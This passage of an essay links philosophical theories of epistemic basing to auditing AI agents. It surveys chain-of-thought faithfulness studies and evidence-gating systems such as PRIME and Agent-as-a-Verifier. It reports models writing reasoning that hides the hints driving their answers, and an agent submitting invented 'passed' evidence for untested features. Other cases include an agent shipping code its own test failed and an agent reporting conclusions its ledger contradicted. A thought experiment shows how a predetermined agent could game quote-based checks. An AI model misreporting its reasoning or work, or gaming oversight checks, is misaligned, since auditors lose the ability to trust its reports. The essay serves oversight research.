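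According to the Encyclopedia, Helen Longino and Robert Audi think that taking a reason to be good is necessary for basing a belief on it, but not sufficient. The reason must also cause the belief in a non-deviant way. Korcz's survey instead groups Longino with Tolliver, as suggesting that taking the reason to be good is sufficient. Audi wants to distinguish a belief guided by a reason from one that is merely the reason's effect. If you believe that your car's brakes squeak, you may conclude that they are worn, but you won't conclude that you are a nuisance unless you also think that squeaky brakes make someone a nuisance. Audi adds that a person who believes something for a reason must be disposed to name that reason without searching for one.

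Adam Leite's *What the Basing Relation can Teach Us About the Theory of Justification* argues, against the common view, that being justified in a belief sometimes requires being able to justify it. His account ties basing to what a person is committed to defending. Leite argues that people can make a consideration their reason by undertaking commitments as they consciously deliberate and justify their beliefs. When a belief turns out to be unjustified, we expect the person to give it up or find better reasons, and we stop taking them seriously if they do neither.

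An auditor could test an agent's commitment to its stated reasons by continuing the conversation. For example, the auditor could say that the maintainers have withdrawn the advisory and ask whether the agent stands by its answer. An agent committed to the advisory should retract the answer or look for another source. But a retraction would be weak evidence that the answer rested on the advisory, because models also give in to false claims. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that have the correct information but accept a user's false premise and write a plausible justification for doing so.

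### Why the doxastic account suits traces

The doxastic account requires less of a trace than the other two, because a trace can include statements of what the agent believes but not runs that didn't happen. For example, the agent might write "The advisory shows that 4.3 fixes the flaw", as someone who believed this would. It can express the same thought more briefly in a citation, or in the reason that some harnesses require before each command. Bondy mentions a related kind of account based on what people would say in defence of their beliefs if someone asked. An auditor can ask an agent to defend its conclusion in the same way.

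However, a sentence in a trace is not a belief. The model may write it because its instructions require a citation, or because such sentences often follow search results in its training text. Leite's *Believing One's Reasons Are Good* also assumes an ability that an agent may lack. It starts from the fact that people can change their beliefs in response to reasons. We can hold them accountable for a belief because they can decide what to believe by evaluating those reasons as best they can. The chemistry agent described earlier evaluated its evidence correctly but did not act on that evaluation.

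### Beliefs about reasons that can mislead

Sincerely believing that something is a good reason for a belief may not make the belief rest on it. The Encyclopedia gives the example of Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult's leader, Exidor, tells him. Exidor says that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this. But if Ezekiel believes that it is raining because he can see the rain, that belief still doesn't rest on his belief in God.

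An agent's instructions may say that the documents it retrieves support its answers and that it must cite one for every claim. The agent can then answer "fixed in 4.3" from memory and cite a retrieved advisory because the format requires a citation. The advisory does name 4.3, so the citation may be accurate, but it reflects the instructions and doesn't show an auditor where the answer came from.

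The doxastic account can also miss genuine basing. Young children seem to believe things for reasons before they have any concept of evidence. Similarly, an agent might output only a version number but change it correctly whenever the advisory changes. Its answer depends on the evidence even though its trace contains no statement of support.

Defenders of the account can reply that the believer needs only a direct awareness that the reason supports the belief, without putting it into words. Moser's causal theory uses such an awareness, and Audi makes a similar allowance for children. This reply may let the account cover children, but it removes the account's advantage for auditors, because any awareness an agent doesn't put into words must be somewhere in the model's activations, which an ordinary trace leaves out.

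People can also be unaware of their reasons or mistaken about them. Korcz imagines a bar that feeds its customers subliminal messages about hot pretzels. The customers come to believe that the bar sells hot pretzels, and arguably know it, without being aware of the messages. In another of Korcz's examples, Wiley's head is full of images of roadrunners from books, films and visits to the zoo. Driving through the desert, he sees a blur cross the road and concludes that it was a roadrunner, because most small blurs in that desert are. But he mistakenly thinks he saw the bird clearly, and would give that as his reason if asked.

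An agent would be in Wiley's position if it settled on its answer from the title in the search results but later cited the last paragraph of the advisory. Its answer would rest on different evidence from what it cited.

### Theories that combine causes and beliefs about reasons

Korcz's causal-doxastic theory allows a belief to rest on a reason in either of two ways. The reason can cause or sustain the belief through a chain that consists only of the person's beliefs, other reasons and inferences, as long as the person has not rejected the reason. Alternatively, the person can take the reason to be a good one, as long as the reason and the belief helped to cause this assessment and the person has no contrary assessment. On this theory, Ezekiel's belief does not rest on his reason, because his assessment comes from Exidor, but the belief of Lehrer's lawyer does rest on the complicated reasoning,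 because the lawyer judged that reasoning by working through it.

An auditor would therefore need to know why the agent cited a source. The auditor could rerun the agent with an advisory that lists 4.2 as safe. An agent that still cites the advisory in support of "yes" is like Ezekiel. If it no longer cites the advisory as support, its assessment depends on the advisory's content. Korcz's theory could then count the original answer as resting on the advisory even if the agent would still have answered "yes" from memory. Such an agent would lack evidential dependence, but its user would at least get a warning, because the answer would come without a source or with a note that the advisory contradicts it.

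Korcz's condition about rejected reasons is easier to apply to a trace. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, someone believes that Pablo Neruda was a great poet because Neruda was a revolutionary and all great poets are revolutionaries. He later decides that this inference is invalid, but comes to believe that Neruda won the Nobel Prize in Literature and that all its winners are great poets. He still holds the old premises, but his belief now rests on the new ones. If an agent writes that an advisory is about the wrong package and continues its search, an auditor has some reason not to count that advisory as a basis for the conclusion, even though it remains in the agent's context.

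One objection to this theory is that joining two conditions with an "or" is ad hoc. The Encyclopedia replies that people do take account of evidence in two ways, by being moved by it directly or by reflecting on it.

According to Ru Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, a conclusion rests on a reason only if the belief that the reason supports the conclusion enables the reason to cause it. Ye compares this with a computer mouse. Pressing the button triggers a movement on the screen only because engineers built the computer in a certain way. The reason is like the button press, and the belief about support is like the engineers' work.

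Ye argues that a stable disposition to respond to a reason, as in Turri's account, is not enough for a belief to rest on that reason. Joe runs whenever he thinks he is late for class, and whenever he runs, he believes that he is running. He is therefore disposed to believe that he is running when he thinks he is late, but being late is not his reason for believing it. It is also not enough for the reason and the belief that it supports the conclusion to cause the conclusion together. Someone might think that the room is hot and that this supports the conclusion that he is perspiring. If these thoughts excite him so much that he starts to perspire and notices it, both have helped to cause his belief, but in a deviant way, by making him perspire.

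To apply Ye's theory, an auditor would need to show that the agent's answer changes when the advisory changes, and that it stops doing so when the agent no longer takes the advisory to be relevant. The auditor could test the second condition by adding a line to each version of the advisory saying that it concerns a different package with the same name. A careful agent's answer should then no longer depend on the version number in the advisory. In some of the reruns described earlier, models expressed doubts about a false tool output and then adopted it. The output caused those answers, but probably not because the models took it to be good evidence.

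Miracchi Titus and Carter, in *What the Tortoise Should Do*, argue that causal and belief-based accounts face the same dilemma. Purely causal accounts fail to rule out what they call "widgets", processes that turn some mental states into others without the person appreciating how the contents are related. For example, suppose a drug makes people determined to run and also makes them believe that running is the most important pastime for their health. Someone takes the drug because she believes it will make her a committed runner. That belief causes her new belief about running and health, but it is not her reason for holding it.

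Accounts of basing that require a belief that one's reasons support the conclusion may lead to a regress. Lewis Carroll's Tortoise accepts "p" and "if p then q" but does not infer "q". Giving him a further premise, that these two support "q", doesn't help, because he still has to draw the conclusion. Miracchi Titus and Carter propose instead that basing is the exercise of a competence that is sensitive to the content of one's reasons. A similar regress arises in traces. If an auditor doubts that a stated reason influenced the answer, adding "I relied on this reason" only gives the auditor another statement whose influence is unknown.

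### Answers that follow an unmentioned hint

Researchers have tested whether a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is faithful to what drives its answers. A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns models about two ways to be unfaithful. A model can write something that does not represent its real reasoning, for example by citing an advisory it did not use. It can also omit something causally important, such as the title in the search results.

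A common experiment tests whether a model's stated reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option when the hint is included, the hint probably influenced its answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used biasing cues such as the order of the options, and found that models wrote plausible justifications that did not mention the cues.

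*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a 2025 result by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned doing so less than 20 percent of the time. *Opening the Black Box* adds that when the hint gave the answer, models often invented a derivation that led to it.

Reasoning models may still improve on earlier ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. However, the comparison used only questions from one test, MMLU, and hints that invited the model to agree with the user.

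We can't infer from these results how often agents fail to mention tool outputs they use. Agents are supposed to rely on tool outputs and often have instructions to cite them, whereas a model has less reason to mention a hint it shouldn't need. The invented derivations are more worrying for an auditor, because they show that a model can write a relevant argument for an answer it reached in another way. An agent whose conclusion was predetermined could do the same with a real advisory.

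A hint that an agent never mentions may still affect its answer through the written reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) had models continue their reasoning many times from chosen points and compared the results. It found that unmentioned hints had a subtle influence that accumulated over the reasoning and persisted even after the hint was removed. An agent's reasoning could therefore help produce its answer without showing where that answer came from. For example, the title in the search results could influence which passages of the advisory the agent discusses, even if the agent never mentions the title.

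### Changing the reasoning and keeping the evidence

Researchers can also edit the reasoning itself. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, added mistakes and paraphrased it, and measured the effect on the answers of Claude models. *Project Ariadne* (2026) applies this approach to agents. It changes a reasoning step and calculates a faithfulness score

φ = 1 − S(a, a′)

where a is the original answer, a′ is the answer after the change, and S measures how similar they are in meaning. If the agent gives the same answer after the change, S is 1 and φ is 0, which suggests that the step made no difference.

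A single comparison can mislead here, as it can with altered evidence. *Opening the Black Box* reports that models sometimes correct a mistake internally without updating the written reasoning. If the agent in the running example wrote "fixed in 4.1" and then answered "fixed in 4.3", the written step would be poor evidence of what its answer rests on.

Two 2025 studies suggest that much of a model's written reasoning has little effect on its answer. In the first, described in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30 to 60 percent of the reasoning steps of leading open models had minimal causal impact on their answers to mathematics questions. In the second, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant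 text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task.

Training a model to write better reasons may not make its answers depend on them. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) penalised a model for unfaithful reasoning, then transplanted internal states between runs to measure how much of the influence on the answer passed through the reasoning. The model's written reasoning appeared to comply, but its answers often did not causally depend on it. Proof-of-Use's citation reward has a similar weakness.

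*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, addresses this question for agents that use tools. It keeps the evidence fixed and compares answers given after visible reasoning, after edited reasoning, and without any visible reasoning. The outcome is the probability that the evidence supports the final answer. If editing a reasoning step changes this probability, the text of that step influences the answer.

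This measure shows whether an answer is supported, not whether the agent based it on the evidence. A predetermined agent whose memory is correct will give a supported answer in all three conditions, and so will an agent that answers directly from the advisory and writes reasoning that has no effect on its answer. To tell these two agents apart, an auditor would have to vary the evidence too. The table shows what we would expect if the agent had read an advisory that names 4.3 and written reasoning that repeats it.

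| Change | Agent that answers from its written reasoning | Agent that answers directly from the advisory | Predetermined agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory names 4.4, reasoning still names 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Reasoning names 4.4, advisory still names 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Advisory names 4.4, agent writes new reasoning | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

The last row is an ordinary rerun with altered evidence, and both agents that use the advisory change their answers there. Only the other two rows show whether the advisory affects the answer through the stated reason. In practice, an agent may notice that the advisory and its reasoning disagree and reread the advisory, so an auditor should check what the agent writes next.

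### An argument that model outputs lack basing

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, published in March 2026, Chacón Sartori argues that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing relations. The argument relies on experiments in which a model, mainly Claude Opus 4.5, repeatedly read measurements, proposed an explanation, chose a change and received feedback. In one task, the model tried to make small programs run faster by changing how a compiler translated them, but it had only indirect measurements such as the cache miss rate (how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory). In the other, it adjusted the training of a small image classifier and could directly observe quantities such as the error.

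| Task | Changes that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72 percent | 41 percent |
| Training an image classifier | 60 percent | 90 percent |

In one program, the model predicted that a change called vectorization would reduce cache misses. The program became slightly faster, by at most 1.3 percent, but the miss rate hardly changed. In the training task, the model correctly recognised that switching to a different training algorithm had caused instability, with sudden jumps in the gradients, which determine how the classifier's parameters change. It capped the gradients, but the error on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.17. Chacón Sartori concludes that the model's explanation was wrong in the first case and its fix failed in the second, so in neither case did a correct explanation lead to a correct action.

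Even so, the model may have based its choice on the reason it gave, because people can act on a bad reason, as Miss Not did. It may have chosen vectorization because it expected fewer cache misses. In the training task, the model's response seems to fit its diagnosis, since capping the gradients is an obvious thing to try when they jump. A doctor who correctly diagnoses an infection and prescribes an antibiotic that fails has still based the prescription on the diagnosis.

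The rates in the table also can't show whether the model's explanations led to its actions, because they measure only how often the explanations and actions were correct. To test that, Chacón Sartori would have had to change the model's diagnosis and see whether it chose a different action. The results are better evidence for the paper's broader claim that a fluent explanation does not guarantee understanding. Chacón Sartori requires correct actions to follow from correct explanations, which is closer to what epistemologists call doxastic justification than to basing alone.

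Chacón Sartori also argues that if the outputs were based on accumulated evidence, they should improve with more feedback. The model's average rate of successful actions was 33.3 percent when it could see the last five rounds and 20.0 percent when it could see ten. But the change varied greatly between programs, with the rate falling from 50 percent to zero for one and rising from zero to 40 percent for another. A model can also do worse with more feedback because it relies on the additional evidence but misinterprets it. Both averages are far below the 72 percent in the main results, and the paper does not explain the difference.

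### When the model needs its reasoning

The evidence for trusting stated reasons is stronger when a model can't reach its answer without writing them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 analyses, one by Emmons and colleagues and one by Sydney Von Arx, for the claim that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into the reasoning, measures their effect on what follows, and links the reasoning's causal role to task difficulty. This fits the probe experiments described earlier, in which answers to harder questions became readable later.

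A likely explanation is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, so to complete a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them again. Levy and colleagues, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, suggest treating such text as an "externalized computational state" instead of a message to the reader.

The original question about version 4.2 doesn't require this. Suppose instead that the user asks for the oldest release that fixes all twelve known flaws in the package. The agent reads twelve advisories and writes down the release that fixed each flaw. Its answer should be the latest release on the list. If it has no memory of these releases and can't keep track of all twelve without writing them down, the list is probably part of how it reaches its answer.

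A mistake in the list can be especially informative about whether the agent used the list. If the advisories imply that the answer is 4.7, but the agent misreads one, writes 4.9 in its list and answers 4.9, the answer probably came from the list. An agent that ignored the list would have little reason to make the same mistake. This is good evidence even in a single trace, although it doesn't establish that the other entries came from the advisories.

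A model may need to write something before it answers without needing what the text says. In a 2024 study described in Quanta, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning. Kambhampati compares reasoning text to the words people mumble to jog their memory, which may hardly matter in themselves. So if a model does worse without its reasoning, the text helped, but the reasons stated in it may not have. To test those reasons, researchers have to change them and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

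It is unclear how far the negative results apply to the newest models. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that weaknesses found on certain reasoning tasks, especially in smaller open models, may not always carry over. But Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubted that the usual reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to reason faithfully.

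Outside auditors also have less evidence about these models. OpenAI has not published the raw reasoning of its models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. When OpenAI released the reasoning behind a mathematical proof in 2026, it published a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Such a summary can explain why the proof works, but it may omit the mistakes and corrections that would help an auditor work out which steps the model relied on.

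## Can an agent be built so that its conclusion must depend on the evidence?

With the methods described so far, an auditor examines a finished run to try to infer what the agent's answer rested on. A developer can avoid much of this work by having a separate program, rather than the model, produce the answer. The agent still searches and reads, but the program records the results and computes the reported conclusion from them, using rules set before the run. An auditor who has the rules can then work out what the program would have reported if the results had been different.

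### Rules fixed before the evidence arrives

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a system for making an agent's conclusion depend on the evidence when the agent checks records against an organisation's requirements. In the paper's example, a company investigates a report of a software flaw if the report has a description and either a link to a published advisory or both a severity rating and a curator-reviewed advisory. If the agent finds that the curator review is missing, it may accept the report anyway or settle for a weaker conclusion without checking the link.

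PRIME is meant to prevent both mistakes. It works as follows:

1. Before any check runs, a person or a model lists the combinations of results that would justify each possible conclusion. Khosravi and Huo call each combination an evidence route. The program stores a digital fingerprint of the list and accepts no changes to it during the run.
2. As the agent runs checks, the program enters the results in a ledger, which marks each condition as unknown, true or false.
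3. When the agent asks to report a conclusion, the program refuses unless the ledger justifies it. Fixed templates supply the wording of the answer.
4. The program tells the agent which unchecked conditions could still justify a stronger conclusion. If the agent stops early, an optional "completion" step runs those checks without it.

For a ledger z, the conclusions that the program may report are

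Auth(z) = {c : z completes a route to c or to a stronger conclusion}

AgentLTL can also withhold an answer until the agent has made the required calls, but PRIME tests whether the results justify that answer.

The order of the steps matters because an agent that could rewrite the rules after a failed check could choose rules that its preferred answer passes. Scientists preregister their analyses for a similar reason. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that the temptation to change the analysis after seeing the results is greater in experiments on AI agents, because trying another version of an experiment takes almost no effort.

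Khosravi and Huo tested whether hidden evidence could influence the rules, using 70 pairs of cases that differed only in that evidence. When they gave the rule-writing procedure only the specification, it produced the same rules for both cases in every pair. When they deliberately gave it the true values and the answers, the rules differed in 78.6 percent of pairs.

### The running example with fixed rules

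Suppose the advisory database stores the affected versions and the first safe version in separate fields, which a program can read without a model. The answer "yes, fixed in ..." is justified only if the ledger shows that the package file gives version 4.2, that the advisory is about this package, that it lists 4.2 as affected, and that it gives a first safe version. The template copies the first safe version from the database. The answer "no" is justified only if the ledger shows that the advisory lists 4.2 as safe.

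The predetermined agent always asks to report that 4.2 has a flaw with a known fix. With completion switched on, the program reports the following:

| Content of the advisory | Agent's request | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 affected, fixed in 4.3 | accepted | "yes, fixed in 4.3" |
| 4.2 affected, fixed in 4.4 | accepted | "yes, fixed in 4.4" |
| 4.2 safe | refused | "no" |
| No advisory found | refused | no answer |

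The reading agent would produce the same four reports. The reported answer now depends on the evidence whichever agent runs the checks, although the predetermined agent's own conclusion never changes.

An auditor can confirm that the conclusion depends on the evidence by changing an entry in the ledger and applying the rules again, without rerunning the model. The proof that a trace alone can't establish dependence still holds, because the auditor also has the rules that turn the ledger into an answer. The routes are in effect a list, written in advance, of what the program would report given other evidence.

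### What the guarantee requires

Khosravi and Huo prove that no behaviour by the agent can make PRIME report a conclusion that the ledger does not justify. They assume that the program records results faithfully and that the templates express only permitted conclusions. The report can still be false. Under the same assumptions, the probability of a false report is at most

P(the rules permit an unjustified conclusion) + P(a wrong result enters the ledger)

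A developer can test these two sources of error separately.

A further theorem covers missed conclusions. It states that completion will reach the strongest justified conclusion if:

- the possible conclusions form a single order from weakest to strongest, and no logical constraints link the conditions;
- the rules are correct;
- every check reads a known location and returns the true value, and no relevant evidence is unavailable;
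- the agent stops without an accepted report while the budget still covers every unsettled check on the routes to that conclusion and to all stronger ones.

The program tries stronger conclusions first, so it may need more than the smallest budget that could justify the right conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, two checks would justify the right conclusion, but the program needs a budget of five to reach it. The running example does not meet the first condition, since neither "yes" nor "no" is stronger than the other, but the guarantee against unjustified reports still applies.

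### Showing an agent the rules and enforcing them

To test whether enforcement is necessary, Khosravi and Huo built 480 tasks from public records of software flaws, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. Each task had three possible conclusions, worth 33.3, 66.7 and 100 points, and an unjustified conclusion earned nothing. The main model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, could make up to 20 tool requests per task.

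| System | Tasks with an unjustified conclusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the rules | 13.0 percent | 17.9 |
| Agent shown the rules and its ledger | 26.7 percent | 38.0 |
| PRIME, refusal only | 0 percent | 30.1 |
| PRIME, refusal and directions | 0 percent | 45.5 |
| PRIME, with completion | 0 percent | 59.2 |

The highest possible average was 59.2, because the records often did not support the strongest conclusion. Showing the agent the rules increased its errors, partly because it reached a conclusion more often. In 67 cases, the agent reported a conclusion even though every route to that conclusion had a failed check in the agent's own ledger.

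PRIME's zero follows from the design of the test, since PRIME enforced the same rules used for scoring and its checks returned the correct values. The 26.7 percent is a real finding about the model, but it does not estimate how often such errors happen in practice, because in 199 of the tasks the researchers had added requirements that the records failed to meet. Some required impossible values, such as "True-alt" for a field that can only be true or false, and an agent that saw "true" there might reasonably have thought the requirement was met. The models were also fairly small. Two others, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-Small-24B, reported unjustified conclusions in 17.7 and 19.4 percent of tasks when shown the rules.

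A simple script with no language model also scored 59.2. Khosravi and Huo accept that scripts are a workable alternative when the location of every piece of evidence is already known. An agent is more useful when the evidence has to be found.

A comparison with another system, HESP, shows that an agent can report a correct conclusion before establishing it. HESP assigns a probability to each hypothesis and stops when one is likely enough. Khosravi and Huo's adaptation of HESP also scored 59.2, but in 11.7 percent of tasks it reported a conclusion before its checks had established it. These conclusions were all correct because HESP had learned from earlier tasks how often each condition held, so it was relying partly on what had usually been true, as the predetermined agent did. Without that knowledge, it reported unsupported conclusions in 5.0 percent of tasks.

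Asking a model to fill in a form helps but, unlike a gate, does not force it to complete each step. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, instructed Claude Opus 4.5 to state its premises and trace each test before deciding whether two code changes would produce the same test results. On 170 difficult pairs, this raised accuracy from 78.2 to 88.8 percent. They write that with this form "the agent cannot skip cases", but their error analysis shows that it sometimes did, for example by assuming what a function does without tracing it.

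### Who writes the ledger

A gate is of little use if the agent can write anything in the ledger. *Nidus* (2026) reports that an agent submitted invented evidence, marked "passed", for software features it had never tested.

In *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model proposes entries and a program grades them. An entry is "cited" if it refers to a line of code that exists, and "witnessed" only if the program has run something and observed the result. If the model writes that it has reproduced a crash, the entry can't be graded higher than "cited". To report a bug, the agent must supply an input that makes the program under test fail when the harness runs it. Using GLM-5, the system produced such inputs for 293 of 475 suspected cases of one kind of bug, compared with 253 for an agent with an ordinary command line.

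An observed crash does not depend on the model's assumptions about the code, but a line the model cites may not support what the model wrote about it.

The same problem arises in PRIME when the evidence is prose. In a separate test of 240 tasks, the model had to make judgments such as whether a trial's description restricted it to adults. It had to quote the text word for word, but 30 of the 298 judgments that entered the ledger were still wrong, and PRIME reported unjustified conclusions in 4.6 percent of tasks. Without directions, it did so in 1.7 percent, because the agent made fewer judgments.

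The predetermined agent could exploit this in much the same way as a grounding check. If the amended advisory still mentions "the fix in 4.3", the agent could quote those words and enter 4.3 as the first safe version, and the program would report the same answer as before.

Khosravi and Huo reduced such errors by asking the same model for a second judgment in a fresh context, without showing it the first. Only matching judgments entered the ledger. Unjustified conclusions fell to 0.8 percent, but the second judgment blocked 46 correct entries along with 19 wrong ones. This check may also miss mistakes that the model makes consistently.

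### Hypotheses that change with the evidence

Fixed routes require someone to list the possible conclusions beforehand. A scientist who asks why a pattern occurs usually can't do this. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) propose the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol for such questions. The agent can add hypotheses as it works, but it must register each one with a probability that it is true, and it can change that probability only by attaching evidence.

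A hypothesis starts as "proposed", moves to "under test", and ends as "supported", "refuted" or "dormant". The software allows "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or more and "refuted" only at 0.2 or less. The agent must give a reason to mark a hypothesis "dormant". It can refine or merge hypotheses only if they already have evidence attached or have reached a verdict.

Takahara and Mizoguchi gave an agent based on GPT-5.5 three questions about crystals. For each, it had to find which structure a particular machine-learned model of atomic forces favoured in a family of compounds, and why. The agent registered 10 to 20 hypotheses per question and resolved all of them. In one run, it gave a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that a known electronic effect explained the pattern, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It raised the probability of another hypothesis, about differences in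 atomic size and bonding, from 0.45 to 0.83.

Takahara and Mizoguchi conclude that the agent's interpretation of the evidence, rather than its initial guesses, determined the verdicts, because the starting probabilities of supported, refuted and dormant hypotheses largely overlapped while the final ones separated cleanly. But the thresholds guarantee a clean separation between supported and refuted hypotheses, wherever the probabilities come from. The agent chooses each new probability itself and certifies that its own computational evidence is trustworthy. An agent with a predetermined conclusion could therefore attach any result to the hypothesis it favours and assign that hypothesis a probability of 0.85.

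The changes of mind are better evidence, since an agent that only defended its first guesses would not have made them. However, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported, and Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested these severely enough. Merged hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, above the threshold for support. The agent may have based these values on evidence for the hypotheses it merged, rather than guessing, but the threshold still did little to test the merged hypotheses.

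The final explanations also correctly predicted structures for compounds that the agent had not yet examined. This supports the explanations, but doesn't show why the agent accepted them. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not test this directly, which they could have done by swapping the computed energies of two structures before the agent received them and checking whether its verdicts reversed.

They did compare the protocol with an agent that planned its work but had no registry. That agent spent 83 percent of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. But it had no tool for recording a belief, while every change to the registry automatically counted as an update. The comparison shows that the protocol makes agents write down their beliefs, but not that it makes them weigh evidence better.

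In the earlier study of scientific agents, Ríos-García and colleagues found that the choice between two common harnesses accounted for 1.5 percent of the explained variation in success, while the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent. They did not test this protocol, but the result is a reason not to expect a harness to correct a model's judgment.

The registry records what the agent claimed and when. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later tampering easy to detect. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) stresses that securing a record this way does not establish that its content is valid.

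### Checking the answer again from outside

Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest adding an independent auditor. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such an auditor for finished runs in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*. It divides the work among six model roles. The first extracts the agent's claims, the second lists the checks they require, and the third looks for gaps in that list. The fourth proposes a way to perform each check, the fifth carries it out, and the sixth reviews the result. An ordinary program then computes the verdict, so no model can award a pass directly.

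The role that lists the requirements for the final result is given the task and basic information about the starting files, but not the agent's account of its work, so the agent can't persuade it to accept an easier goal. The system also saves the evidence from each check so that others can repeat the check. In the running example, the verifier would open the advisory itself and compare it with the agent's answer. The predetermined agent would pass while its memory was correct and fail once the maintainers named 4.4.

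One case shows the value of evidence that others can replay. An agent's fast program for a matrix calculation passed the benchmark's tests, but the verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the result broke a condition stated in the task. One of the agent's own tests had failed in a similar way, but the agent had delivered the code anyway.

Sun and colleagues also used the verifier to choose among five recorded runs on each of 89 command-line tasks. The choice mattered on only 36 tasks, which had both successful and failed runs. The verifier succeeded on 30 of these, compared with 24 for a method that had the same model score the transcripts. A tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied runs was correct, which favours a system with a few verdict levels over one with finely graded scores. The scoring method's best published result, with another model, was about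 28.

In two of the six misses, the verifier accepted a failed run because its checks relied on the agent's own output. In two others, it rejected the only correct run because it read an instruction too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks. With a stronger model in every role, the verifier corrected some errors of this kind, but it still accepted a database repair after comparing it with the database that the agent had repaired.

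When agents could consult the verifier as they worked, they solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks, up from 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks, up from 37. Each agent ran once on each task. Verification made the runs take roughly ten times as long, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation and the chance to try again.

### Choosing the checks and the rules

Even with a reliable ledger, someone has to decide what to check and when to stop. In a test with 319 clinical-trial registrations, PRIME's agent usually made the three checks needed for the weakest conclusion and then stopped, even after three reminders that named the one field it still had to read. Completion solves this if the program can run the remaining checks, but the program can't make a judgment that requires a person or a model, or look in places nobody has listed.

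Agents can be better than a fixed procedure at deciding where to look. When each piece of evidence could be in any of three fields and the budget was tight, PRIME's agent scored 51.5, compared with 40.3 for a script that tried the fields in order. With twice the budget, the script scored 58.5 and the agent 48.8, because the agent stopped too early.

The rules can also omit a relevant provision. Khosravi and Huo had a model write rules from the United States regulation on reporting clinical trial results, and applied them to 1,999 registrations. Judged against an independent public tracker, the conclusion was too strong for 70 registrations (3.5 percent). Most of these errors involved sponsors who had filed a certification, which can extend the deadline. The model had left that provision out of the rules, so checking the evidence more carefully would not have helped.

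In the running example, the rules would need to cover advisories that the maintainers have withdrawn or replaced. Otherwise the agent could complete a route with the old advisory and never open the correction. The reported answer would then depend on the evidence in the ledger, but the ledger would lack the correction, which is the most important evidence.

### When a dependable report is enough

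Suppose a court recorded a finding on each piece of evidence and computed its verdict from those findings by a fixed rule. If Miss Not had no part in making the findings, her suspicion of Mansour's looks could not affect the verdict, although it would still be her reason for thinking him guilty. If she recorded the findings herself, her suspicion could easily influence them.

PRIME separates the report from the model's opinion in the same way. The agent that contradicted its own ledger 67 times had access to the relevant results. A gate would have blocked those conclusions without making the model more responsive to evidence. Training that rewards sensitivity to evidence is meant to change the model itself, but that change is harder to verify.

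For many purposes, only the report matters. A company that wants to know which of its packages have known flaws needs correct rules, a program that reads the right fields, and staff who act only on the reported answers. The model's own conclusion does not have to depend on the advisories. But if a model has to interpret some of the evidence, the company also needs to know how often those interpretations are wrong.

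How the model responds to evidence still matters when it decides something the rules do not cover, such as which explanation to investigate next or what advice to give in its own words. It also matters when the agent acts outside the gate. For example, an agent might report "yes, fixed in 4.4" from the ledger and then install 4.3 from memory. To prevent this, the developer would have to make the installation command take its version number from the ledger too.
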